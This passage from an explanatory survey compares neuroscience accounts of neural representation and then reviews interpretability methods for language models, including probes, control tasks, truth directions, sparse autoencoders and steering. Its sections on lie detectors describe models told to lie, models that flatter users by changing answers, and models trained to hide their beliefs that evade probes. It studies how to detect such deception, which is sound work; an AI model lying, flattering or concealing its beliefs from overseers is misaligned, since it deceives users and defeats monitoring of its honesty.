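| deCharms and Zador | A relation to a feature, and an effect on behaviour | Not a separate requirement | Through behaviour | Only with a further standard |
| Baker, Lansdell and Kording | Correlation, causal role and purpose | Not a separate requirement | As the purpose the behaviour serves | Yes, relative to that purpose |
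| Pohl and colleagues | Tests of sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality | Experiments have to discover it | Through the task; goals as contents are set aside | Yes, once the feature and the code are known |
| Baker, Lange and colleagues, Level 1 | Any non-spurious statistical dependence | Nowhere | Nowhere | No |
| Level 2 | Decoding with a limited decoder, or similarity of geometry | As readability by an assumed user | As relevance to an assumed task | Yes, relative to the assumed user or task |
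| Level 3 | Interventions, and errors traced to their causes | Often left open | Through the behaviour to be explained | Yes, when a state causes a failure |

The same result can mean different things in different frameworks. Pohl and colleagues treat a successful linear decoder mainly as a lower bound on sensitivity, whereas Baker, Lange and colleagues treat it as a typical Level 2 result, because "linear" is an assumption about the reader. Invariance is one of four dimensions in the first framework, but one of several things that make a format usable in the second. Specificity has no separate role in the second framework's three levels, so a very noisy response can count as a representation at all of them.

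### Agreement or legitimate plurality

Pohl and colleagues think that researchers already agree on what a representation is, but that nobody had spelled the agreement out. Baker, Lange and colleagues argue instead that there are several concepts suited to different projects, and they doubt that a single definition would satisfy even all of them. On their view, a researcher who finds representations everywhere and one who finds few may not be disagreeing, because they are using different concepts.

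Survey evidence doesn't settle whether neuroscientists share the four dimensions. If they did, telling them that a brain area's response had a function should have made them more willing to say that it "represents" something, but Favela and Machery's study found no detectable effect. However, the study described the function in little detail, and people can follow a rule in their work that they don't apply when answering a questionnaire.

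A better test would look at what researchers do when a case meets some of the dimensions but not others. Suppose decoding shows that an area carries information about faces, and later interventions show that nothing in the brain uses that information. If researchers implicitly agree that function matters, they should then withdraw or weaken the claim that the area represents faces. If there are several legitimate concepts, only researchers who want to explain behaviour should drop the claim. One could check this in the papers that cite such interventions, but neither group reports having done so.

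Brain–computer interfaces are one project where different standards make sense. An engineer who wants to control a robotic arm needs neural activity from which a decoder can recover the intended movement, and it may even help if that activity moves no muscle. Whether the brain already uses the activity matters somewhat in practice, though it may not seem to. Baker, Lange and colleagues cite research on macaques suggesting that the patterns that can control an interface are largely those already well established in the monkey's brain, presumably because they already have effects there.

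The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Neuroscientists could agree about which relations are relevant to representation but disagree, depending on their purposes, about which are required. The three case histories support agreement about relevance. They don't show whether neuroscientists agree about what is required, because researchers who have tested every dimension never have to decide which ones they could do without.

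Accepting several meanings of "represents" does not resolve every disagreement, either. Two researchers who disagree about whether a parietal response depends on the size of the dots cannot both be right, whatever each means by the word. Researchers may also use the same level and still disagree about whether a face area made a mistake.

### Why information alone cannot produce an error

People often see a face in an electric socket. Baker, Lange and colleagues imagine that sockets produce exactly the same activity in the fusiform face area as faces do, although the study behind the example found differences. That activity would either misrepresent the socket as a face or correctly represent something face-like.

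Suppose a researcher shows 100 pictures: 45 faces, 5 sockets and 50 houses. The area responds to every face and every socket and to no house. Here is how its response scores for the two candidate contents:

| | "Face" | "Face or socket" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.76 | 1 |
| Mistakes among 100 pictures | 5 | 0 |

If the content is "face", the response also has an invariance of 0 to whether a picture shows a socket, because sockets account for all of the response's variation among pictures without faces. The measures therefore support "face or socket" as the content, which would mean that the area never misrepresents a picture.

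This will happen with any such response that doesn't vary at random, because the feature "whatever makes this area respond" has a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Every apparent mistake becomes another thing that the response is about. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or". Someone who wants to call the socket a mistake needs a reason other than the statistics to prefer "face".

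Baker, Lange and colleagues give two such reasons at Level 2. The first is that a response may not serve the system's task, as when the task is to identify other people and the response is to a socket. The second is that the reader may be unable to use all the information in the response. In the earlier two-neuron example, a linear threshold could be right at most 75% of the time. A system limited to that reader would make errors the other 25% of the time, even though the neurons' responses contained the information needed to avoid them.

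Both reasons depend on assumptions about the system. A researcher who thinks the area's task is to flag anything worth a second look will consider the response to the socket correct. At Level 3, the researcher looks for failed behaviour that the response caused. Trying to talk to the socket would count, but most people merely notice the resemblance, so there may be no failure to explain.

Baker, Lansdell and Kording add a purpose, which gives a firmer answer, but a representation can serve its purpose while being inaccurate. Missing a predator harms an animal far more than fleeing from a shadow, so a good alarm system will raise many false alarms. Each is an error even though the system is working as it should.

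### Prism glasses

Information also doesn't measure whether a neuron's activity leads to the right action, as prism glasses show. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a neuron fires only when it is on the left. The neuron carries 1 bit about the object's position. If the person puts on glasses that flip the image, the neuron fires only when the object is on the right, and the person reaches the wrong way. The neuron still carries 1 bit, and its sensitivity and specificity are still 1.

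Pohl and colleagues suggest describing such errors by looking for the *neural code*, a rule that assigns an estimate of the feature to each pattern of activity. Suppose a line leans 30 degrees to the right and a participant reports 25. If the code assigns 25 degrees to the activity on that trial, the brain misrepresented the line. If it assigns 30, the error arose later.

Information can't identify the code, because a rule that adds 5 degrees to every estimate preserves all the information. Pohl and colleagues therefore rely on functionality to identify it. The right code is the one that later processes use to read the activity. When someone has just put on the glasses, those processes treat the neuron's firing as "left", so the firing misrepresents an object on the right.

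Baker, Lange and colleagues suggest another description, *misuse*, in which the visual system still has good information about where the object is, but the system makes an error in turning that information into a reach.

People who keep wearing such glasses get better at reaching. Recordings might show that the neuron's response stays the same while its effect on the arm changes. One could conclude that the response has acquired new content, or that the brain has stopped misusing the old content. The recordings fit both conclusions because both involve the same causes and effects. To choose between them, researchers would need a theory of what gives the response its content.

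### Imagined routes, goals and motor commands

Place cells sometimes fire as if a mouse were travelling along a route it has never experienced. Researchers interpret this as imagining or planning. No actual journey corresponds to the activity, so at Level 1 it isn't about anything. Pohl and colleagues set imaginings aside for the same reason. They are acceptable at Level 2 because the activity has content that could help with a later task or with learning.

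To interpret the firing, researchers usually rely on how the same cells fire when the animal is actually at a location, and assume the cells still represent that location when the animal is elsewhere. The standard of correctness also has to change. An imagined route isn't wrong just because the mouse is sitting still, but it might be wrong if it passes through a wall.

With goals and motor commands, the world is supposed to match the neural activity, rather than the activity matching the world. The participant in the apple experiment can want a ripe apple when every apple in sight is green, and the goal is not mistaken. If somebody bumps the participant's arm on the way to the apple, the action fails to match the motor command, but the command is not false. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that a complete framework would have to cover such cases.

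Level 3 accommodates them more easily because it ties content to what a state normally brings about. But commands are hard to separate from mere triggers, since every motor neuron makes something happen. Sprevak and Fallon summarise an answer from Zina Ward, that a state represents an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about in a way that doesn't depend on one particular behaviour. A state that gets the apple to the participant's mouth with either hand would be a good candidate, unlike one that always contracts the same muscle.

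### Content from information and learning

The frameworks thus rely on something outside the measurements to decide what a response is about. Philosophers have proposed several candidates. *Situated Neural Representations* (Piccinini, 2022) lists six problems that a theory of content should solve. Three concern what a response is about and whether it can be wrong: *misrepresentation*, *indeterminacy* and *distality*. To solve indeterminacy, the theory should choose between descriptions such as "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing". To solve distality, it should explain why the response of someone seeing a flower is about the flower, when the light and the activity in the retina also correlate with that response.

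Fred Dretske based his account of representation on information. In a simple version of the idea, a state carries information about something if its occurrence makes that thing more probable. As the face and socket example showed, this version has trouble explaining error, so Dretske appealed to learning. During a learning period, a state acquires the function of indicating something, such as a face. If a socket later triggers that state, the state misrepresents the socket as a face.

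Piccinini objects that nobody has found a principled way to say when the learning period ends. Some abilities have a critical period early in life, but brains generally keep learning. If a child saw sockets while learning about faces, or if an adult's response to sockets is part of continued learning, the state might have the function of indicating both faces and sockets.

### Content from biological function

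Ruth Millikan, Nicholas Shea and others also base content on function, but they derive a response's function from a history of selection or learning that favoured it because of what it did. Downey (2017), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, explains how this allows for error. If natural selection preserved a response because it picked out one thing, the response misrepresents an unnatural stimulus that sets it off in the laboratory. Sockets are too recent to have shaped the evolution of the face area, so on this account there is a reason to interpret its response as "face" rather than "face or socket".

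However, evolutionary history often doesn't settle what a response represents. The frog's ancestors survived because the small moving things they caught were food, so selection favoured a response to things that were both small and moving and food. Theorists who agree that function determines content still disagree about which of these descriptions gives the content. Evolved functions also fit recent abilities poorly. The visual word form area, which responds to written words, may have evolved to represent faces and objects. If only evolved functions counted, the area would misrepresent words whenever someone read. A theory that includes learned functions avoids this problem, but it must then explain how learning changes content.

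Downey's more basic objection is that a theory of function can tell us what a representation is about only once we have established that there is one. Ramsey's *job-description challenge* is to explain how a state functions as a representation in a system, and what we gain by calling it one. A pump in a garden fountain keeps most of the water in the lower bowl, but saying that it represents where the water should be doesn't explain it any better. Selection could favour a neural mechanism that works like the pump.

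Piccinini tries to solve all six problems of content together by treating neural representations as parts of a simulation that the brain keeps correcting as the animal moves and acts. Suppose someone sees a horse on a dark night and activates a simulation of a cow. The simulation predicts that the animal will look more like a cow from closer up and that it will moo. If the person's simulation of a horse would predict the coming sights and sounds better, the cow simulation was a misrepresentation. The same process favours simulations of distant objects over simulations of their effects on the eye. As the person walks forward, the image on the retina grows but the horse does not, so a simulation of the horse predicts what will happen next better than a simulation of the image does.

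This standard works well for the socket, which doesn't move or speak as a face would. It works less well for an animal with few alternatives. A frog that cannot simulate cardboard has nothing better to activate when it sees a cardboard worm, so by this standard it has made no mistake. Piccinini says the indeterminacy between "food" and "small moving thing" doesn't matter if the two occur together in the frog's natural surroundings, but in the cardboard experiments the small moving thing isn't food.

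### Content from resemblance

A map represents a region by having a similar structure, and brains may contain something comparable. Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, uses a standard definition with four conditions:

- Each relevant part of the representation corresponds to one part of its target, and a relation between the parts corresponds to a relation in the target.
- This similarity guides the system's actions, so that a better match makes success more likely.
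- It can still do so when the target isn't affecting the system, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip with a map of Tokyo.
- The system can detect errors, for example because the map keeps leading it astray.

This account easily accommodates imagined routes and makes clear what counts as an error, such as a map that puts Rome north of Paris. But structure alone does not determine what is being represented. For example, the responses (s, n) to the four apples form a square, with one side for ripeness and the other for colour, and the square fits equally well if the two labels are swapped.

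Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structure in the brain that meets the conditions. A single neuron's response fails because there is no agreed way to divide it into parts that stand for parts of a stimulus. Maps on the cortical surface also fail, though they look more promising because neighbouring patches of sensory cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the body. Their spatial layout doesn't itself guide behaviour, since behaviour should stay the same if one could move the neurons around while keeping their inputs, outputs and connections.

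Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats infrared sensors connected to the part of the cortex that maps the body. In some rats the wiring matched the map's layout, so that a forward-facing sensor went to the region for the head, while in others it did not. All the rats eventually learned to tell infrared lights apart well, but those with the orderly wiring learned faster. The result is weaker than it looks, because changing the wiring also changed which sensor supplied each neuron, and because the layout may have sped up learning.

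The hippocampus is harder to dismiss, because the relevant relation there is which cells tend to activate which others, rather than where the cells sit, and changing that relation would change what the system does. Facchin replies that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so one cell corresponds to many things, like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome. Similar overlap in the motor cortex even seems to help, since more sites there come to represent more than one limb as young animals gain control of their movements.

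The reply is strong against maps made of single neurons but weaker against populations. In the visual cortex, no single neuron's firing rate identified the tilt of a line, but comparing two neurons did. Similarly, a pattern across many place cells could correspond to one location even if every cell also responded to other things. Facchin accepts that a set of possible responses can mirror a set of stimuli, but the definition requires a single representation to resemble a single target. The conclusion therefore depends partly on that requirement, which a defender of structural representation could reject.

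### Content as a description

Frances Egan gives up the search for a natural relation that fixes content. On her deflationary view, neural mechanisms and the mathematical functions they compute are real, but content is a gloss that scientists add to explain how a mechanism contributes to some ability. For example, a circuit might subtract one neuron's firing rate from another's, and scientists might describe the result as the tilt of a line to explain how the circuit helps an animal see. If the same difference tracked something else in other surroundings, the computation would be the same but scientists would describe the result differently.

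*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) suggests that talk of representing external objects gives neuroscientists a convenient justification for studying distant causes, such as a face, while ignoring the steps in between.

The deflationary view suits the three-level framework, in which content can depend on whose task one is explaining. Baker, Lange and colleagues use the example of a distressed baby. For the baby, the internal state that leads to crying may represent only the baby's own discomfort. In the system of baby and parent, the same state represents a need for help. Neither description has to be the only correct one.

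A drawback is that error also becomes relative to the explanation. The response to the socket is a mistake if a scientist is explaining how people recognise one another, but it may be correct if the scientist is explaining how they notice face-like patterns. However, a person who reaches the wrong way while wearing prism glasses misses the object whichever explanation anyone prefers. Egan can accept that the reach failed and that the failure has a cause in the brain. But on the deflationary view, there is no further fact, independent of explanatory aims, about whether the visual response was false or the rest of the brain misread it.

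## Reading features out of artificial neural networks

A language model can give a correct answer in one conversation and contradict it in another. Researchers test whether its internal activity distinguishes the true answer from the false one, using the same kinds of decoding model that neuroscientists apply to brain activity.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of *layers*. Each layer recalculates a token's list from its current numbers and those of the tokens before it, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at a layer are its *activations*, and each position in the list is a unit. The activations together are the response, *r*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain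 that researchers usually read the activations at the end of a sentence because information only flows forwards, so the activations at earlier tokens cannot reflect the whole sentence.

A *probe* is a decoding model trained on activations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one for each of six moral categories, such as care and fairness, on a small model with 2,048 units per layer. Each category had 40 sentences with moral content, paired with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that a sentence has moral content. Training adjusts 2,049 numbers to fit the 64 sentences in 32 of the pairs. The other eight pairs are used for testing, where each mistake lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

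Many studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks false ones above true ones.

### What is easier than in a brain

Researchers can record every unit's activation in an artificial network, and in principle the same text always produces the same activations. They can also test the network on any text, including thousands of pairs that differ by a single word. Specificity is easier to interpret without noise. If a text's truth explains only part of a unit's variability, other properties of the text must explain the rest.

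Mutual information is less useful here because, if a layer's activations preserve the whole text, they carry all the information in it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that an expressive enough probe with enough training data could then learn any task. The same problem arises for object identity in the retina. Baker and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often call any hidden layer's activity a representation of the input. A claim that the layer represents a particular feature also needs evidence about the format of the information.

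One way to check whether a probe's score depends on what a network has learned is to test the probe on the same network with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Four kinds of probe for true statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised network and 1.0 on the trained one, so the higher scores depended on something the network had learned.

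### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy for expressive probes was the *control task*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

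| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large probe could have got much of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored well because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

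*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This is a good reason not to use selectivity to measure how much grammar a layer contains. The objection matters less if selectivity is used only as a warning about what the probe can memorise.

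Control tasks don't show whether a probe is reading the target property or a feature correlated with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the target property, but the colour cell from the orchard is a counterexample. A probe reading that cell gets ripeness right for 90% of apples. If each apple were labelled at random, the probe would be right about half the time on new apples, so its selectivity is 40 points.

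Researchers can control for a correlated feature if they know what it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states recovered it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. This comparison resembles conditional sensitivity because it measures what the probe can read once position is fixed.

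### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported one of the first successes with truth probes. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes' success on the sixth subject suggested that they had found something general. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model with an extra set of 10,000 statements, and their probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and layer.

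Levinstein and Herrmann then added the word "not" to the statements. Probes that had labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly were right on only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated statements about companies, accuracy was 43% to 56%. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements on the other subject to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training set. The test with the added training data is weaker than it looks, because negated statements still made up only about 3% of that data.

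The failure is easier to understand if *s* is whether a statement is true and *n* is whether it contains a negation. Suppose a unit responds when the subject and the description belong together, as Paris and France do:

| Statement | True? | Negated? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Responds |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | Silent |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | Yes | Silent |
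| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Responds |

Among affirmative statements, the unit's sensitivity to truth is 1, and its invariance to negation is undefined because truth explains the whole response. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, sensitivity and invariance are both 0, while conditional sensitivity is still 1. These scores are the same as the XOR cell's. Testing on new subjects cannot reveal them if every statement is affirmative.

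Real activations probably contain a mixture of signals. *Truth is universal* explains the failure with two directions in the activations, one that follows truth whether or not a statement is negated and one that reverses under negation. Suppose one unit responds +g to true statements and −g to false ones. Another responds +h and −h to affirmative statements but swaps the signs for negated ones. A simple probe weights each unit by the difference between its average responses to true and false training statements. If all the training statements are affirmative, the weights are proportional to g and h, so the probe gives these totals:

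- true and affirmative: g² + h²
- true and negated: g² − h²

The totals for false statements are the same with the sign reversed. If h is greater than g, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If half the training statements are negated, the second unit's average difference is zero, so the probe gives that unit no weight. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites made probes generalise better.

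Both signals appear in a more recent model, where their relative strength varies by layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers, where the probes also worked on negated statements.

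Results also depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 or 13, near the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions in balance. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from the choice of layer.

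Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that Levinstein and Herrmann's result doesn't seriously undermine probing, because a probe that follows a feature correlated with truth has still found information about truth, though indirectly. Yetman compares this to the primary visual cortex, which responds most directly to patterns of light on the retina but still carries information about objects. The comparison works when the correlation holds across the situations of interest, but less well for negation, which reverses the correlation. Over a balanced set of statements, the Paris unit alone carries no information about truth.

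### Truth, likelihood and obedience

Features other than negation can also mislead a truth probe. A true statement is usually also likely, and in a model trained to be honest, it is usually the answer the model is supposed to give. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests that separate truth from both of these properties. They had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as an ordinary assistant.

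Most of eight earlier probes scored well at first, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also ran two further tests, one in which the false answer was more likely than the true one, and one in which only the false answer followed a formatting rule. For example, if the question was 7 + 6 and the instruction was to use square brackets, the probe had to score "(13)" higher than "[11]".

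| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | False answer likelier | False answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
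| The new probe's mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures are for Llama 3.3 70B. The new probe is an ordinary linear probe trained on data that included negated statements, as well as questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. For those questions, the true answer was both unlikely and contrary to the instruction, so neither likelihood nor obedience could serve as a proxy for truth.

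The formatting test shows that earlier probes were sensitive to whether the model obeyed instructions, but this doesn't fully explain why they failed with the characters. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to one prompt had the worst formatting score in the table, yet it did well when both answers followed the same character instruction. In another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the likelihood test, the formatting test, and a third test about characters' private beliefs, but scored only 0.171 with the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more misleading features to find.

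The same problem arises with flattery. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, definitions and events in fiction. Probes for one kind generally worked on the others, but they performed close to chance when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. Training a raw language model to be an assistant seems to contribute to this. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on such lies in the raw version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the assistant version.

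A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that the model also contains general truth directions. As they acknowledge, though, a probe could get the same result by combining narrower signals. If one unit followed truth only in factual statements and another only in answers to a flattered user, a probe that added them together would work for both, even though neither unit was general.

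Probes also depend on the prompt and on how hard the statement is to check. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's output could change with the sentences that came before the statement. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple facts, probes trained with and without an added question about whether the statement was correct had almost unrelated directions. Probes trained on statements that required counting over two cities scored 0.57 on statements that required counting over five, while a probe trained on the harder statements scored 0.82. The harder statements thus had a readable truth signal, but it differed from the one the first probes used.

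The hardest test for a lie detector is a model that has learned to lie, rather than one told to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hide their beliefs. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs, which favoured this detector.

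### Features as directions

A linear probe gives each unit a weight, and the list of weights defines a direction in the space of possible activations. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks represent features as such directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some.

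Whether a feature is linear can depend on how the researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues discuss a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes correctly identified whether a disc was black or white only 62% to 75% of the time, but correctly identified whether it belonged to the player about to move 99% of the time. A disc's colour is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is. The network's activations therefore resemble the earlier pair of neurons, which together determined *s* even though a weighted sum of them could not recover it.

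Some features do not fit on a single direction. In two language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. Along the direction that points to Sunday, Sunday scores 1, Saturday and Monday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 would pick out Sunday perfectly, and similar probes would work for the other six days. A researcher could therefore report seven features and miss the circle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found that different features involving time form circles, lines and clusters, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which numbers form a spiral.

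Whether the circle counts against the hypothesis depends partly on how the hypothesis is defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A version that lets a feature occupy a plane can include the circle. Lee and colleagues report concentric layers for word position in an older type of network. These are harder to include because no straight line separates an inner ring from an outer one.

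The strong hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for current types of language model, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The weak hypothesis has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because its failure for one feature doesn't rule it out for the others. Lee and colleagues recommend stating the model, layer, feature and data set each time the claim is made, which makes it testable but much narrower.

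Directions would also let a network store more features than it has units. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea, called *superposition*. For example, two units have room for three directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present, the reading along its direction is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. If two are present, their readings are 0.5 each and the third is −1, so a threshold of 0.25 still identifies which features are present. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme works as long as few features occur at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if a linear readout has to recover them.

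### Sparse autoencoders and two kinds of "feature"

A probe can only look for a feature that a researcher has already chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits activations into a large number of new units, called latents, without any labels. One part of it calculates the latents, *z*, from the activations, and another part uses them to reconstruct the activations as r̂. A common version trains both parts to minimise

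‖r − r̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity in the latents, with weight λ. For the three directions above, an autoencoder with three latents could describe each feature by activating one latent. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, turns 2,304 activations into about a million latents, of which around 107 are active at a time. An autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet produced a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

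Researchers usually call these latents "features", which conflicts with the word's meaning in neuroscience. In the apple experiment, the feature is ripeness, a property of the apple. A latent is a number calculated from the network's activity, so it belongs to *r*, not *s*. *Position* (2025) calls the number a feature and the property of the input a concept. Yetman notes that machine-learning researchers often use "feature" for both. The linear representation hypothesis adds to the confusion because its features are usually properties of the input, while its directions are in the network.

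"The model has a feature for harmful requests" may mean only that someone found a latent whose strongest responses were all to harmful requests. The latent could still be inactive for most harmful requests, so finding it would not show that the network recognises them in general.

### Scoring the latents

Two rates describe how well a latent matches a concept. *Precision* is the share of its activations that occur when the concept is present, and *recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate it. Precision is close to specificity and recall to sensitivity, but they are not the same. Suppose one text in a hundred is a harmful request:

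| Latent | Precision | Specificity | Recall | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for half the harmful requests and nothing else | 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Fires for every harmful request and as many harmless texts | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first latent's specificity is below 1 because something other than harmfulness decides which harmful requests activate it.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures precision and recall directly by testing autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Researchers have no such list of features for a real language model, so they use substitute measures. For precision, they usually use an automated interpretability score. One language model describes the texts that activate a latent, and another uses the description to predict whether new texts will activate it. The score is high if the latent's activations fit a clear description,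 but it can easily miss texts that fit the description and do not activate the latent.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for those silent cases. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and had it write 10 more like them. They define a latent's "sensitivity" as the share of the new texts that activate it, a rate like recall. Of 2,061 latents from the Gemma autoencoder, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts do not seem to explain the failures. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of texts that had failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that had activated them.

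About 6% of the latents that looked clear missed at least half of the new texts. The true share could be quite different, because Tian and colleagues excluded nearly four-fifths of the latents they sampled, either for activating too rarely or for failing to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a latent for mathematics may not activate when a narrower one for algebra does.

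Another way to name a latent is to remove a concept from the input and see whether the latent's activity changes. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using a network trained on scalp recordings of electrical activity. Removing a brain rhythm may change the recording more than the comparison edit does, and a bigger edit can produce a bigger response whatever it removes. Even with the two edits matched in size, removing the alpha rhythm changed the latents' activity 1.42 times as much as the comparison edit on average, and changed it more in 19 of 27 combinations. This is evidence that the latents as a whole are somewhat sensitive to the rhythm, but it doesn't show that the response is specific to the rhythm or that any single latent represents it.

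## Testing whether artificial networks use the features found in them

A probe can find a feature in a network's activations even if later layers don't use it. To test whether the layers use it, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Researchers have much finer control over a network than anyone has over a brain, because they can change any unit by any amount, undo the change and run the same input again.

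### Four ways to intervene

*Ablation* removes something from the activations, often a single direction. If r is the list of activations and v is the direction, Bartoszcze and colleagues give the formula as

r′ = r − (r·v / |v|²) v

Here r·v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With activations (3, 1) and direction (1, 1), r·v is 4 and |v|² is 2, so the new activations are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The reading along v is now 0. The researcher then checks whether behaviour that depends on the feature gets worse. In an example from Yetman, removing information about parts of speech should harm a model's grammar. If the removal only makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses, the removed activity had no role in grammar.

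*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the network's activation r, giving r′ = r + αv, and the researcher checks whether the output shifts towards the feature. In an experiment Yetman describes, researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet at an artificially high value. The model then brought up the bridge where it normally wouldn't and described itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for brain science changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

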